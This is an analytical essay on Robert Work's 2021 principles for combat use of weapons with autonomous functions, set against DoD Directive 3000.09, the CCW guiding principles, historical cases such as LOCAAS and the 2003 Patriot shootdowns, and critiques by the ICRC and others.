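# Robert Work's 2021 principles for the combat use of weapons with autonomous functions

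## Who wrote the principles, and what US policy said in 2021

In April 2021, Robert O. Work, a former US Deputy Secretary of Defense, proposed seven principles for fighting with weapons that can find, choose or attack targets on their own. His central claim is that people exercise judgment over lethal force when they decide to start an attack, and that a weapon may then finish it without supervision.

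Work proposed the principles in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank in Washington. He wanted the Department of Defense, together with the White House and the State Department, to consider adopting them, both to guide commanders and to shape the American position in international talks. Those talks had begun in 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and by 2021 they were largely about how much a human must do, and when. Many states and campaigners favour a standard of "meaningful human control", which people usually read as requiring more human involvement during the attack itself. The United States had a looser standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", but had never specified what would satisfy it, which Work tried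 to do. His principles put the human decision at the start of the kill chain, the steps from detecting a target to attacking it, and make supervision of the later steps optional.

### Work's career and earlier views

Work retired from the Marine Corps as a colonel in 2001, after 27 years. He was Under Secretary of the Navy from 2009 to 2013, then chief executive of CNAS for a little over a year. In May 2014 he became Deputy Secretary of Defense, the Pentagon's second-ranking post, and he served under three secretaries before leaving in July 2017. He was later vice chairman of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a 15-member panel that Congress created in the 2019 defence act. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the panel (Breaking Defense, 2019).

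Work's interest in robotic weapons long predated the principles. In *20YY*, Work and Brimley (2014) argued that guided weapons were spreading to America's rivals, that crews and crewed platforms were becoming too expensive to field in large numbers, and that cheap unmanned systems would fill the gap. They expected these systems to grow steadily more autonomous, with much of the technology coming from commercial firms. The foreword to a later CNAS report describes the 2014 paper as the intellectual foundation of the "third offset strategy", the plan Work later promoted at the Pentagon for keeping a technological edge over rivals.

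*20YY* said little about regulation, but the law professor Matthew Waxman (2014) drew out an implication in *CNAS Report on War in the Robotic Age*. He reasoned that if the human share of a decision varies with the mission and the surroundings, and shrinks as the machines improve, states will struggle to agree where a ban should begin. Waxman already opposed a ban, but his point anticipates the structure of Work's later proposal, which fixes one moment at which a human must decide and lets everything after it vary.

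Work's emphasis shifted between 2014 and 2021. In 2014 he and Brimley rejected the idea that precision makes war cleaner, writing that it makes the battlefield more lethal. By January 2021 he was arguing that autonomous weapons should make fewer mistakes than people do and so reduce casualties. "It is a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis," he said at a public meeting of the Commission, according to Dastin and Dave in *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*. He was still calling the benefit a hypothesis then, but in the April report he expects it. His 2014 and 2021 positions can both be true, since a weapon may kill more soldiers and fewer bystanders.

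### Directive 3000.09 and its definitions

Work wanted to build on Directive 3000.09, a policy the Pentagon issued in November 2012. According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), no country had previously announced a policy on fully autonomous weapons. The original directive was still in force in 2021, with a few administrative changes from 2017.

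The Department of Defense's 2012 directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sorts weapons by whether the weapon or a human operator selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator". A semi-autonomous weapon system is supposed to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by a human operator". Human-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons designed to let an operator step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. None of these definitions mentions artificial intelligence, so a weapon running simple, decades-old software can be autonomous, and one that uses machine learning extensively can be semi-autonomous.

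Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous then depends on what it means to select a "specific target group". Suppose a surveillance aircraft finds twenty tanks moving in column along a road. An operator decides to attack that column and fires a weapon that releases small guided munitions above it, each of which finds its own tank. The weapon is semi-autonomous because a person chose the column, even though nobody decided which munition would hit which tank. Now suppose the operator knows only that the enemy has tanks of a certain model somewhere in a valley, and sends a weapon to search the valley and strike any vehicle that matches. That weapon is autonomous because the operator has chosen only a description of the targets and not the actual vehicles, some of which may not have arrived yet.

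Work addresses this point in a note because some readers of the directive thought that munitions choosing among the vehicles in a group violated Pentagon policy. The directive's text supports him, since its definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes target groups. He also quotes a passage as a general rule that semi-autonomous weapons may not engage targets no operator has selected, but in the directive that sentence applies to weapons on unmanned platforms that have lost communications. This mistake doesn't weaken his argument, which rests on the definition. A bigger problem is that the directive never defines a "specific target group". It doesn't limit how widely a formation may spread, or how outdated the operator's knowledge of its position may be, before an attack on the formation becomes a search for tanks.

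### What the directive required

The basic rule was that both kinds of weapon had to be designed so that the people in charge of them could apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The directive's glossary does not define that phrase.

The directive also imposed several more concrete duties. Developers had to test hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and test again after any later change. A weapon had to complete its engagement within the time its commander intended, or else break off or ask for new human input. Trained operators had to be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off. The people who ordered or carried out an attack had to act with appropriate care and within the law of war. Lawyers had to review the weapon. Much of this was meant to prevent what the directive calls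 unintended engagements, meaning force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target.

Two under secretaries of defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff also had to approve some weapons before formal development and again before they entered service. If the military need was urgent, these officials could ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense, a post Work held from 2014 to 2017, to waive the requirements of that review. The Deputy Secretary could not waive the legal review.

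Many weapons were exempt from this process. Semi-autonomous weapons could go through ordinary procurement. So could autonomous systems that used non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment, and human-supervised weapons that did not select people as targets and defended a manned base or vehicle against sudden or massed attack. The directive did not cover cyber weapons, mines or unguided munitions.

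The directive therefore did not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, where the weapon stops at a step and waits for a person to act. It also did not require a human on the loop, where the weapon proceeds while a person watches and can stop it. Gregory C. Allen's analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), gives two examples of senior officers misstating the policy in the months around Work's report. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements for the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said policy required a human within the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. In April General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, said that a lethal effect against a person required a human in the decision-making process, and that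 he thought this was well within current policy.

Allen corrects both, and Pelini was plainly mistaken. Murray's remark is harder to judge, because it is close to what Work proposed if the human in the process can be the commander who launches the weapon, but describes a rule that did not exist if the human must approve the particular shot.

Allen also reports that by 2022 no part of the department had tried to take a weapon through the senior review process that Work praised in 2021. He offers this as proof of how demanding the review was. He may be right, but his own examples suggest another explanation: people who could have applied believed the weapons were forbidden.

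### The other texts on the table

In November 2019 the states in the CCW endorsed 11 guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons. Their expert group had agreed on ten in 2018 and added one on human-machine interaction in 2019. *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, by Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, reprints all 11. Under the principles, the law of war applies fully to these weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command, and states must review new ones for legality. The added principle calls for enough interaction between human and machine to keep the use of a weapon lawful, which may take different forms at different stages of the weapon's life. The remaining principles cover matters such as hacking, proliferation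 and the protection of civilian technology.

States could agree to this because it did not settle whether humans must exercise "control" or "judgement" over these weapons. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin write that most delegations spoke of "human control" while the United States argued for "human judgement", and that the American delegation had "human control" struck from the group's 2019 report as a stand-alone phrase. The Arms Control Association reported that the CCW meeting that endorsed the principles could not agree to begin work on a legal instrument.

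Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British group that campaigns for public scrutiny of weapons, criticised the 11 principles in the group's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019). He called the new principle useful, "but only as a placeholder", since it gives little guidance on what the interaction should be. He also argued that the text treats accountability and responsibility as the same thing. The chain of command can hold a commander accountable for an attack even if he was not reasonably responsible for how it turned out, because his superiors authorised a system with too much freedom of action. Requiring that some human always answer for the weapon does not prevent this. Work's principles borrow the CCW's language on responsibility and the chain of command, so Moyes's objection applies to them too.

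The Pentagon added its own text in February 2020, when it adopted five ethical principles for AI after 15 months of work by an advisory panel, the Defense Innovation Board. The principles apply in and out of combat. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* lists them as responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The most awkward to apply to weapons is "governable", which includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. That could mean a link to a missile in flight, or only a way to withdraw a faulty model from service. Work presents his principles as a complement to the five but does not address this question, although it would arise with a weapon that finishes its attack unsupervised.

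The final report of Work's own Commission, published in March 2021, came closest to his position. Its chapter on weapons, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, concludes that properly designed and tested autonomous weapons can comply with the law of war, provided a human commander or operator authorises their use. A human must still weigh military advantage against harm to civilians. Once a person has authorised an attack on a target or group of targets, the later steps can run autonomously and that person remains accountable. The commissioners added that a weapon that spends a long time in a changing city may need fresh human authorisation more often than one under the sea or in space. They judged existing Pentagon procedures adequate and opposed a global ban, partly because nobody could verify one and partly because they expected Russia or China to break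 any promise to comply.

Work's report shares whole lines of argument and some wording with this chapter, but he rejects more requirements for human control. The Commission argues against mandatory in-the-loop control, calling it neither realistic nor desirable to make a human explicitly authorise every step of an engagement. Work uses the same words to reject a requirement for real-time supervision with the ability to switch the weapon off. He therefore also opposes mandatory on-the-loop control, which requires much less of the operator. Because Work was the Commission's vice chairman, its support for the arguments they share is hardly independent confirmation.

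### Why Work thought new principles were needed

Work asked what another list would add to the existing directive, two sets of principles and Commission report, and he gave two reasons for writing one. First, the understanding of autonomy and AI in weapons had matured since 2012, and the debate over them had become sharper and broader, so the Pentagon had a chance to lead in setting norms. Second, existing policy was not specific enough. The directive barely covered how a human decision to use a weapon connects to what the weapon does next, and the AI principles were too general to guide anyone in combat.

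Work had been blunter at a private meeting in Washington, where, as vice chairman of the Commission, he said the directive covered only weapons that existed in 2012 and needed revision to cover AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *Nat'l Security Experts Cite Need to Revise DoD Directive on Autonomous Weapons*. The directive's text does not support this, since it applies to the design and development of weapons in general, and its senior review is for systems that nobody has built yet. In the April report, Work took the milder and more defensible position that the process was still useful but needed something alongside it.

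Even the milder claim is too broad, because the directive had rules for using weapons as well as for building them. Commanders had to use each system in keeping with its testing, its approval and the training of its operators. But the directive had no test for judgment, so a commander could read all of it and still not know whether deciding to launch was enough, or whether someone had to keep watching afterwards.

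### Workshops and reviewers

Work developed the principles with the help of a series of CNAS workshops on lethal autonomous weapons. He thanks the participants as a group without naming them, so a reader cannot tell whether critics of such weapons took part.

Work names four people who commented on the draft. Paul Scharre had led the Pentagon working group that drafted the 2012 directive (Scharre 2023, introduction). He later moved to CNAS, where he ran a programme that grew out of *20YY*. Michael Horowitz was an adjunct fellow there in 2015, when he and Scharre wrote *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a paper on what the term "autonomous weapon" should mean. By 2022 Horowitz directed the Pentagon office in charge of revising the directive, and in January 2023 DefenseScoop quoted him explaining the new version to reporters. Work lists the other two, Shawn Steene and Jason Stack,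 without giving their posts.

Scharre and Horowitz knew American policy about as well as anyone outside government could. Their comments are therefore good evidence that Work had read the directive correctly, but weaker evidence that its approach would persuade people who had never accepted it. Work's thanks to them also don't show that they endorsed the paper. He takes sole responsibility for any errors, and CNAS takes no institutional position on policy.

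## The historical record behind the proposal, and what it shows

Work bases his case for letting a weapon finish an attack unsupervised largely on precedent. He concludes in his CNAS report that weapons with autonomous functions have worked "safely and reliably in combat for eight decades", and he expects AI to make them more discriminating. His claim covers weapons as different as torpedoes that steer towards a submarine and missiles that search dozens of square miles for a target, but most of the combat experience comes from the simpler ones.

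### Weapons that attack what a person picked

Work's history starts with the Mk-24 "Fido", an air-dropped torpedo that first saw combat in May 1943. An aircrew chose a German U-boat and dropped the torpedo. Hydrophones around its middle picked up the submarine's noise, and the torpedo steered towards it. The main safeguard was that the crew chose one boat in one place. Work puts Fido in the same class as several later weapons that guide themselves to a target a person has chosen, including the Bat (a radar-guided glide bomb used against ships in 1945), the heat-seeking Sidewinder missile, and modern laser- and GPS-guided bombs.

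Two-stage munitions leave more of the target selection to the weapon. With the CBU-105, an air-dropped bomb, the operator picks a group of vehicles, and 40 small munitions called skeets use laser and infrared sensors to find their own targets within it. According to the Pentagon's inspector general, the intended targets included trucks and support equipment as well as tanks and artillery. The sensors are therefore unlikely to exclude a civilian truck in the group.

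The skeets can reach only a small area, which limits the risk. Work gives this area as 1,500 by 500 feet, or 15 acres if the bomb releases them from higher up. These figures, which he took from Wikipedia, are inconsistent, since the area for the lower release is already about 17 acres. He writes that the weapon had a "devastating effect" in Iraq in 2003 but gives no rate of mistaken attacks for it or for any other weapon in his history.

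### Weapons that search for their own targets

CAPTOR, which entered service in 1979, was a mine that held a torpedo and was anchored to the deep ocean floor. People chose where to lay it and when to activate it. In a war with the Soviet Union, it would have detected a hostile submarine by sonar and released its torpedo without human supervision. Work has good reasons for calling the risk extremely low. There were no civilian objects at that depth, the mine did not target surface ships, and allied submarines would have known where the minefields were. But he mentions no case of CAPTOR attacking anything in war, and the Pentagon's directive doesn't count mines as autonomous weapons.

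Other weapons moved around to search. Operators fired the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM) of the early 1980s towards an enemy ship's estimated position. If the ship was no longer there, the missile used radar to search the area the ship could have reached since launch. Work describes two general limits on weapons that choose their own targets. The weapons attack only if what their sensors detect matches an entry in a library of approved targets, and their operators restrict the area and duration of the search. How well those limits would have worked for TASM is unknown, because the Navy never used it in combat and later retired it.

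### Why LOCAAS never entered service

The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) was the most ambitious weapon in the history Work recounts. It was a small missile for finding mobile ballistic missile launchers, whose crews would fire, drive off and hide. People would choose the search area and the kinds of target, and the missile would choose the individual vehicle to attack. It could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles, which is more than 2,000 times the area one CBU-105 covers, and attack anything that matched a target in its library. If the search area was closer, the missile would have fuel left to search more ground.

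The tests went well. Graham Warwick of FlightGlobal reported on the last of three flights by an unpowered version, in which a light aircraft released the test vehicle about a mile from its targets. The test vehicle picked out a Scud missile launcher from a group of tanks, and Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, said it would have scored a direct hit if it had carried a warhead. The weapon could evidently tell one military vehicle from another at short range, but searching 62 square miles of countryside with civilian traffic on the roads is a much harder task.

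Work says the Pentagon's leaders never fielded LOCAAS because they thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially when the missile searched a wider area or for longer. A data link could have let the missile request new instructions, but it would have added cost and created new vulnerabilities. Work explains the leaders' concern by quoting the directive's time limit on engagements, but that rule dates from 2012, years after the main events in the programme.

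Documents from that time are about money and technology. The Department of Defense Inspector General audited the powered version in May 2001. According to the office's *Summary of Reports Issued and Participation on Management Advisory Teams* (2001), the Air Force Research Laboratory had planned to spend another $24 million over two years refining the technology after it met its requirements, without any assessment to justify the expense. The summary doesn't mention unintended engagements. A month later, the Department of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2001) recorded an extra $16 million for flight tests after a review of defence strategy, so the department was then expanding the programme. Five years later, *Powered low cost autonomous attack system* (2006) still described a technology demonstration. Its subtitle calls the missile a "network-centric munition", which suggests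 that the laboratory was by then exploring some kind of data link.

None of this refutes Work. A one-paragraph summary of a spending audit might well leave out the danger to civilians, and officials may have become more worried later. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a United States paper for the CCW talks, also gives him some indirect support. It explains that a Pentagon working group studied past practice, including lessons learned, before the department issued the directive. The rule Work quotes may therefore record a concern that weapons like LOCAAS had raised. But Work does not say which official made the decision or when, and demonstration programmes often end for other reasons, such as cost.

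The explanation matters because LOCAAS is Work's only named example of restraint. He argues that the American military has shown it will scrap a promising weapon if it cannot be confident of using it lawfully or thinks it too risky. If he is right about LOCAAS, that counts in the Pentagon's favour. But LOCAAS never entered service, so it can't also count towards eight decades of safe use. TASM was never used in combat either, so Work has no combat evidence about weapons that search a wide area for their own targets.

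### Patriot and the 2003 shootdowns

The autonomous weapons with substantial use in combat are air defence systems, chiefly the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both have automatic modes for raids too large for crews to handle. People decide where to put the system, what it should defend and when to turn on the automatic mode. The system then selects incoming objects and fires at them, and an operator can take back control. Work notes that this ability is especially important when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace.

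That was the situation in Iraq in 2003, when Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Work's report doesn't mention it. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success: the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage. But the shootdowns killed three aircrew. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, explains that the system had misclassified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. US Patriot units made only 11 engagements in the war, so 18% of them were against friendly aircraft. Two shootdowns is a much lower rate when compared with the 41,000 sorties that coalition aircraft flew, but the board's point was that with so many friendly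 aircraft in the sky, even a very unlikely error will eventually happen.

Larry Lewis describes the F/A-18 case in *Redefining Human Control* (2018), a study for CNA, which analyses military operations and is separate from CNAS. An early-warning aircraft had tracked the jet as friendly, but the Patriot system did not connect that track with its own. The operator ordered the firing units into operating mode without examining the information about the target, and the system fired a few seconds later. Work cites the same study for its figures on Afghanistan, so he had access to its account of the F/A-18 case.

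The shootdowns cast doubt on both Work's claim of safe and reliable use and the view that a supervising human makes an automatic weapon safe. A person was supervising, but the Defense Science Board found that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. According to Hawley, earlier tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but engineers never fully fixed the fault and operators' training didn't cover it. He calls the underlying mistake "undisciplined automation", which means automating tasks without working out what that leaves for people to do and whether they can do it. The board and Hawley's team both wanted operators to have more control over the system's major actions, and Hawley's team also wanted much more expert crews.

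### The evidence that autonomy reduces harm

Work also argues that autonomy has made war less destructive for civilians, first because it has made weapons more accurate. In the Second World War, half the bombs that American aircraft dropped over Germany landed more than 3,300 feet from their targets, a distance known as the circular error probable. Commanders sent formations of up to 1,000 bombers to improve the odds of a hit. Guided weapons now miss by tens of feet or less on average, so an attacker needs fewer of them and can use smaller warheads. This is strong evidence for autonomous guidance, but it is not evidence for or against autonomous target selection, because a more accurate bomb still hits the wrong building if a person or machine selected the wrong target.

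For mistakes of that second kind, Work cites Lewis's research, which attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. Work's note says that Lewis analysed more than 1,000 incidents. That number isn't in the 2018 study and presumably comes from a private email from Lewis, which Work also cites. The note refers to half of the incidents, while the study refers to half of the casualties, and the two may differ.

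Cases in the CNA study show how these mistakes happen. In Kunar province in 2011, soldiers who had come under attack every day for a week saw figures on a nearby ridge, one apparently with a weapon slung across the back. They were girls cutting grass with sickles, and the attack on them killed one and wounded four. In Uruzgan in 2010, analysts watching drone video told the drone's crew that children were with a group of vehicles, but the troops who decided to attack never learned of it. The strike caused 23 civilian casualties.

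Work infers that AI is likely to reduce such errors. The cases show that people make them, but not that a machine would make fewer. On the ridge in Kunar, software might also have mistaken a sickle for a rifle, and better image recognition would have helped little in Uruzgan, where the analysts had already seen the children. To support the inference, Work would need error rates for people and machines doing the same task in similar conditions, but he gives none. Lewis recommends that states collect this kind of evidence by comparing autonomous weapons with other weapons.

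Some of Lewis's other findings support Work's emphasis on human judgment early in the kill chain. From 2009, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan made more of its decisions at the planning stage. For example, it studied normal civilian activity before an operation so that soldiers would be less likely to mistake it for a threat. Civilian casualties fell over time with no apparent harm to the missions. But Lewis also describes an analysis that weakens Work's case. It found that drones in Afghanistan had civilian-casualty incidents at ten times the rate of manned aircraft, despite the drones' high-resolution cameras and precise weapons. Lewis blames a complicated command structure and poor sharing of information, and he limits the finding to that period and setting.

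Work's best-known example is the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. He attributes the mistake to overloaded commanders and suggests that better automated data processing might have prevented it. His notes cite a television documentary and a book by Scharre. The Department of Defense's official inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), supports much of this. The ship's Aegis system worked as designed, and its data showed the airliner climbing throughout, but a crew member reported that it was descending. Another had linked it to a signal that probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, and identified it as an F-14 fighter. Navy medical experts thought that, under stress, the crew might have interpreted the evidence to fit the attack they expected.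 The captain, who was also fighting Iranian gunboats, had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The investigators concluded that he might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data system.

This is a good argument for giving a captain clearer information, but a weaker one for letting the system decide whether to fire. Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review of the inquiry that Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. Without the F-14 label, he wrote, the airliner would still have been an "unidentified assumed hostile". An automatic system set to engage anything in that category would also have fired. The *Vincennes* crew misread accurate data, whereas the Patriot crews in 2003 trusted an incorrect classification. Whether it is safer to rely on the machine therefore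 depends on whether the machine or the crew is mistaken.

Work expects AI to reduce attacks on friendly forces and civilians, and damage to civilian infrastructure. He also expects weapons to share information about targets after launch and coordinate their strikes, so that an attack needs fewer weapons. But he warns commanders not to expect too much of AI, because it is brittle in unexpected circumstances, and says the military must improve its testing and training. Both qualifications are serious, because an enemy will try to create unexpected circumstances.

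Work names air defence as an area where AI can improve identification. According to Hawley, Patriot's developers had already responded to its misclassifications with more technology, including more AI, but the system and its crews together were still too unreliable at identifying aircraft. The AI of that period was far weaker than what Work had in mind in 2021. Better software would make fewer mistakes, but crews who rarely saw it fail might be even less inclined to question it.

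## The seven principles and the human decision they rest on

Work's principles are rules for the people who use autonomous weapons. The seven in his CNAS report come to this:

1. A responsible chain of human command must guide and oversee any use of a weapon with autonomous functions. It sets the objectives, methods, rules of engagement and limits.
2. Only people may decide to start a kill chain that could cost lives. This includes the decision to activate a weapon that will choose its own targets.
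3. People cannot transfer responsibility for the use of force to a machine. The law of war binds people, who must distinguish soldiers from civilians, weigh civilian harm against military advantage and take precautions.
4. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must know enough to judge whether an attack on a specific target is lawful. That covers the weapon's expected performance, the doctrine for its use, the intended target and the surroundings, including any civilians. Commanders and operators also need clear doctrine and proper training.
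5. Once a person has started the sequence, the weapon may finish it without further human oversight, within authorised legal, ethical, operational, spatial and temporal bounds.
6. An attack meets the standard of appropriate human judgment if the weapon's choice of target belongs to a sequence "tied directly to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack". In-the-loop and on-the-loop control are optional. Commanders use them where the time, the area and these principles call for it.
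7. Commanders must act on evidence that a weapon may be behaving unlawfully or not as expected. They must investigate any unintended engagement of noncombatants to find the cause, such as bad design, poor training, faulty intelligence or enemy hacking.

The first three principles are mostly uncontroversial. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants new limits on these weapons, but it accepts in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. The dispute is over what that person has to know and whether deciding at the start is enough.

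Principle 6 supplies the test for appropriate human judgment that the directive lacked. Under Work's rule, deciding to launch can be enough if the decision is to carry out a lawful attack, and principle 4 sets out what a person needs to know to judge that. Principle 6 also calls for supervision wherever commanders can't comply with the other principles without it. So if a commander can't learn enough before launch, it seems that somebody must supervise the weapon after launch or it must not be launched. Work never spells this out, but it limits when the decision to launch is enough on its own.

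Principle 7 mostly applies after the event. If a weapon has no data link, a commander who learns that it is not working as intended can only hold back the next one. The duty to investigate covers only harm to noncombatants, so it would not have applied to the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, although the more general duty to act on evidence would have.

### One bomb and forty submunitions

Work's main example is the CBU-105 and its 40 skeets, which attack within seconds of release. He argues that keeping a human in the loop would require 40 operators, each watching one skeet and permitting or aborting its attack.

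The lack of time is a stronger part of this argument than the number of operators. Forty people with perfect video would still have only seconds to recognise a vehicle and decide, and they would probably add little to the judgment of the person who chose the target group. The difference matters because Work extends his conclusion to on-the-loop control, in which one supervisor could disable every skeet with a single switch. The lack of time is still an objection to that arrangement, even though it needs few staff.

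The example is also a defense of a kind of attack that some of Work's critics already accept. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019) considers a salvo of missiles that coordinate so that no two hit the same target. If a person has ordered them to destroy a specific line of tanks, the paper attributes the choice of targets to that person and places the attack at its highest level of human control.

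The ICRC is stricter. It counts sensor-fused munitions, the class that includes the skeets, as autonomous weapons because the user doesn't choose which object will trigger a strike. But it would restrict most such weapons rather than ban them. A seconds-long attack on tanks in a small area without civilians would satisfy most of its proposed limits, though perhaps not its call for effective supervision.

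### A weapon that keeps searching

The principles are harder to apply to a weapon such as LOCAAS, the missile designed to search 62 square miles for mobile launchers. Suppose a commander has good intelligence that launchers are hiding in such an area, knows how the missile performed in tests, and sees little traffic on the roads. He decides to attack and launches the missile. Twenty minutes later, while nobody is watching the area, buses full of evacuees stop beside a launcher. The missile finds the launcher and attacks. The launcher is still a military target, but the harm to civilians may now be excessive.

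An area of 62 square miles is about eight miles across, so a vehicle travelling at 30 miles an hour could cross it in about 16 minutes. It would cross the 1,500-foot strip that one CBU-105 covers in about 34 seconds. The commander's knowledge of the scene will usually stay accurate until the skeets strike, even allowing for the bomb's fall, but it may not stay accurate throughout a missile's search.

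Work's only direct protection against this is the phrase in principle 5 about spatial and temporal bounds. The phrase hardly matters for the CBU-105, whose design already keeps the area small and the time short, but it is crucial for a searching missile. Work gives no maximum area or duration and no method for setting either. "Authorised" implies that the chain of command sets the bounds, so a commander could comply with principle 5 by authorising a very large area for a very long time.

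The ICRC gives no figures either, but it offers a test. When activating the weapon, the user must judge whether every strike it could make would be lawful, across the whole area and period of use, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. A commander who sends a weapon to search busy roads all day would probably fail this test, because too many things could happen. Work could have adopted the test without giving up his central claim, since the commander applies it before launch.

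*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack two years earlier near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in which a swarm of ten drones killed at least two soldiers. A Ukrainian drone maker said that AI identified the targets and that the users expected everything in the selected area to be dead. A person chose the area and launched the drones, so the attack arguably met principle 6. Whether it met principle 4 depends on what the operators knew about who else might be in the area.

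### What counts as a human decision

Principle 5 uses the example of targets, or specific groups of targets, that human operators have designated, which describes a semi-autonomous weapon. But principle 2 also covers weapons that choose their own targets. On a narrow reading, a person may activate a missile that searches for its own target, but principle 5 doesn't permit the missile to complete the attack on its own. On a broad reading, the designated targets are only an example, and principle 5's permission covers every weapon with autonomous functions.

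Work very likely meant the broad reading, because he introduces the principles as guidance for both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. But his argument about the 40 skeets concerns a weapon whose target group a person has chosen, so it doesn't cover all the weapons his principles would permit. Principle 4 adds to the difficulty because it calls for people to judge an attack on "a specific target", but the person who launches a searching weapon may know only the type of target it will look for.

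Principle 6 requires a direct tie between the human decision and the strike, but Work doesn't explain what makes a tie direct. If an unbroken chain of cause and effect is enough, the order to activate a CAPTOR mine would be directly tied to a torpedo the mine released months later, and almost any autonomous strike would qualify. Hardly any would qualify if the person must know the particular target. A limit on time or area would be a standard between these two, but the principles don't set one.

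There is also a legal question of whether one launch is one attack or several. Work treats the launch and everything that follows as one sequence under one decision. The ICRC notes that views differ, but holds that each time the weapon selects and engages a target, it carries out a separate attack that began at activation. On the ICRC's view, the person's single decision must justify every strike.

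*Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, takes Work's position further than he does. It argues that using an autonomous weapon replaces a person's live decision with a procedure that people specified earlier and encoded in software, not with a decision by the machine. This fairly describes where the weapon's behaviour comes from, but people who specify a procedure in advance cannot know that buses will stop beside the launcher, even if the software counts as human control.

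### The case for control during the attack

Amoroso and Tamburrini credit Article 36 with putting "meaningful human control" at the centre of the debate through papers it has published since 2013. The group wanted such control over individual attacks. Amoroso and Tamburrini themselves give human control three purposes: to stop a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians, to ensure that someone is legally responsible, and to leave decisions about life, injury and property to a moral agent. A decision at launch can at least partly serve the last two purposes, but it cannot stop a weapon that malfunctions later.

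Amoroso and Tamburrini rank human control on five levels. At level 1 a person selects the targets and starts the attack, and at level 2 a person chooses among targets a program suggests. At level 3 the program selects the targets and a person must approve the attack. At level 4 the program selects and attacks unless a person vetoes it, and at level 5 it does both alone, following goals people set earlier. Amoroso and Tamburrini would make levels 1 and 2 the default. They would allow level 3 for targets planners have already identified, or where a person confirms that no civilians are present, and level 4 only for defence against incoming weapons. Work's principles could permit all five levels.

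Amoroso and Tamburrini reject level 5 even when people limit where and when the weapon can attack, unless the limits are so tight that every targeting decision is traceable to a person. Their test case is Brimstone, a British missile that can search a "kill box" for targets. The operator must believe that targets are there, since the missile cannot loiter, but Amoroso and Tamburrini still find a "missing link" between the person's decision and the missile's choice. They call it a borderline case. They want more control over weapons that loiter, swarm or use learned behaviour, because these features make a weapon less predictable.

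Their scheme also has a drawback: it would require a person to approve each attack on a crewed vessel, even on the high seas. This would rule out the CAPTOR mine, despite its low risk to civilians.

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), which Work quotes in a note, calls supervision, intervention and the ability to deactivate a weapon "absolute minimum requirements". An effective supervisor needs to know what is happening, have enough time to act and have a working link or physical control. The ICRC warns that even this does not solve every problem, since people trust machines too much and may shift moral responsibility onto them. The Patriot crews of 2003 fit the warning about too much trust. Because of these risks, the ICRC also wants limits on a weapon's task, area and duration.

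The same paper separates reliability from predictability. An anti-radar weapon that loiters over an area may be very reliable, attacking the right kind of radar signal every time, but its user still doesn't know which radar it will strike, when, or whether civilians will be nearby. So even if Work's claim of eight decades of safe and reliable use is true, it doesn't address much of the ICRC's concern.

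ICRC (2021), a position paper published two weeks after Work's principles, adds that circumstances can change after launch and invalidate the user's judgment. The risk grows with the length of the attack, the size of the area, the number of strikes and the complexity of the surroundings. The paper proposes a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict, and another on those that target people. The ICRC (2026) repeated both proposals in March.

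Work's principles make no special rule for weapons that target people, which is a serious omission. A soldier can become a protected person within seconds by surrendering or being wounded too badly to fight. The ICRC points out that a soldier laying down a rifle may look much like one preparing to fire it to a sensor. A commander launching a weapon cannot judge a surrender that has not happened yet. A shell can also kill someone who is trying to surrender, but a weapon that searches for human targets for hours would encounter people trying to surrender far more often.

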